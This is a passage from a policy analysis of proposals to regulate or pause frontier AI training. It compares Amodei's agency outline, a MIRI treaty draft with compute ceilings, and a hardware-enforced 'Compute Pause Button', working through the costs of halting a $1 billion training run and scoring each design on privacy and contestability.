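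To prove that version, Sacks would need to show that the rules burden smaller rivals without a matching gain in safety. Whether the waiting period does so depends on the meaning of "significantly greater capabilities". If it means greater than the best existing model from any company, the wait binds the leader first and gives its rivals time to catch up. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, a start-up that is still behind would also have to wait, although its new model adds little danger that the leaders haven't already created. Testing can also burden smaller companies more, since a $20 million audit adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run but 20% to that of a $100 million run. Congress could address both objections by applying the rules only to models that advance the frontier.

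Any such law will have to wait for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats to be more willing to act but the White House to be unenthusiastic.

### What AI employees asked for

Employees as well as companies in the AI industry have asked for a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*.

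The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when systems above a given level of ability come into existence. The signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down, and a government could grant their request by funding verification research without halting anyone's work.

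The letter is modest evidence against the charge of capture, because many people who would have to live with a slowdown wanted the option of one. But the evidence isn't independent, since the signatories' employers benefit from public trust, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts both supported the letter.

### A treaty with a compute ceiling

The employees wanted an international effort, and Lifland thinks one is necessary. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown.

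*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one draft of such a deal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI applications.

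| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Registration, in a monitored facility |

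The ceiling is very low by current standards. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and the Lyon company's planned model would take about ten times as many. The Malaysian university's 800 H100s could complete a banned run in 49 days.

An international technical body would monitor the registered facilities and could adjust the limits as technology changed. A government that suspected a breach would first raise it with the other government, and could then take the dispute to the coalition's executive council. A state could withdraw after giving notice. Only governments could use these procedures, so a laboratory would have to persuade its own government to argue its case.

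The limits are low because algorithms keep improving, so a ceiling at today's frontier would soon allow models more dangerous than today's. A flat ban is also simple to check, and rival states can't accuse each other of bending it for a favoured company. But it also bans harmless models for translating languages or designing proteins, unless the coalition makes an exception.

The draft does badly on privacy, the test that compute governance is supposed to pass easily. Sixteen H100s rent for about $2,150 a day at the 2024 price used earlier, which a small company or a university department can afford. They would take 24 days to reach even the monitoring threshold and almost seven years to reach the level at which training is banned. The registration rule presumably covers clusters this small because people could otherwise combine unregistered clusters for a large run. It would still not cover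 households, so the chip rules alone would deserve partial credit.

But the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Ideas can't be counted the way chips can, so a government can enforce this ban only by finding out what individual researchers are working on. That is surveillance of individuals, even if nobody wears a freedom tag. Supporters could reply that states already restrict research on certain weapons, but a great deal of AI research needs only a laptop and a good idea, so many more people might come under suspicion.

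### The Pause Button

A third design also takes most of its mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues call for a "Compute Pause Button" that would make a banned run technically infeasible as well as illegal. Besides the licences, registry and built-in caps described earlier, they want legal controls on how many chips factories may make and export.

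They would use compute as the trigger, because tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial limit for a training run. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the limit, and regulators would have the power to change it quickly.

The panel would use capability tests to choose the new limit. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel could lower the limit. For example, if 5 × 10^24 operations were enough to match performance that once took 10^25, the panel might halve it. This is a sensible use of imperfect tests, because an error in one test would slightly shift a general limit rather than condemn a particular company's model. According to the paper, the panel would also need a substantial safety margin until such tests improve.

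For a laboratory, though, the revisions would usually make things worse, because a run that was over the limit this year would probably be even further over it next year.

The scheme is more intrusive than its focus on hardware implies, because it also includes identity checks on buyers and location checks after the sale. It is also a long way off, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technical and diplomatic work remains.

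### An order to stop a $1 billion run

Suppose an American laboratory plans a $1 billion training run on about 74,000 H100s. At the speed and price used earlier, the run would last 100 days, cost $10 million a day and take about 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

The designs would stop the run at very different points. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be illegal before it began, and it would pass the ceiling after about 13 hours. With a limit of 10^25 in the hardware, the Pause Button would stop the chips on the sixth day, after the laboratory had spent about $52 million. Amodei's agency might act much later, because some abilities appear only during training. If its evaluators raised the alarm on day 50, the laboratory would already have spent $500 million.

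The table counts days from the moment the run has to stop.

| | Amodei's outline | MIRI draft | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The laboratory can answer with its own risk assessment and the evaluators' findings | The laboratory can ask its government for help, but its safeguards are no defence | The chips have stopped, and no argument can restart them |
| Day 30 | Any hearing depends on the process that Congress writes | Its government may have raised the matter with the coalition | The expert panel may be reviewing the limit for everyone |
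| Day 365 | The run could resume if the safeguards had caught up | The ban continues unless the coalition changes it or the state leaves | The limit may have fallen further |

If the government stops a training run late, the laboratory can save the half-trained model and resume later, so it doesn't lose the $500 million at once. The main cost is idle chips, at up to $10 million a day, or less if the laboratory uses them to serve customers. The saved model also loses value as competitors advance. An early stop wastes less money, but it comes before anyone has evidence about that particular model, so the laboratory has nothing specific to rebut.

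The government should therefore need more evidence to impose a longer halt. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that finishing the run would cause a disaster, and that a halt would prevent it. A 30-day halt costs at most $300 million, so it is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than $6 billion of damage. A one-year halt costs up to $3.65 billion, so the damage would have to exceed $73 billion.

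Some AI disasters could easily exceed both figures, so long halts may still be justified. The figures support a law that lets an agency stop a run immediately on thin evidence but requires it to justify the halt more fully as time passes. For example, an order could lapse after 30 days unless the agency gave written reasons and answered the laboratory's reply, and after 90 days unless a court or an independent panel confirmed it. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to ageing evidence in Kadi's case.

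A court or panel might let a dangerous run proceed because the agency couldn't prove its case in 90 days. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the laboratory to prove at the 90-day stage that its safeguards are adequate.

### How the three designs score

None of these designs is in force, so the marks are based only on their written text. "Unknown" means the mark would depend on details of a future statute or treaty.

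| Test | Amodei's outline | MIRI draft | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Contestability | Partial | Partial | Unknown |
| Reviewability | Unknown | Partial | Unknown |
| Sunset | Unknown | Absent | Unknown |
| Resistance to capture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Pluralism of gatekeepers | Absent | Partial | Unknown |

Amodei's outline loses a mark on privacy because evaluators with an employee's access could see staff messages and perhaps users' data. A law could fix this by limiting what evaluators may copy or take away. The outline scores zero on pluralism because the outside testers and evaluators supply evidence but have no vote on the agency's decision.

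The MIRI draft gets partial marks for contestability and reviewability because governments can answer an accusation and take it to the council. A laboratory has no direct right to do either. On pluralism, the coalition has several members, but they would all rely largely on one technical body's findings.

All three designs offer some resistance to capture. The two compute ceilings leave officials little room to favour one company's run over another's, so lobbyists would focus on the people who set the ceiling. Amodei's agency would judge companies one at a time, so its contacts with them would matter more. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, shows that Anthropic had been asking for such a power since June, and an agency that regulates its most prominent advocate should disclose every meeting with it.
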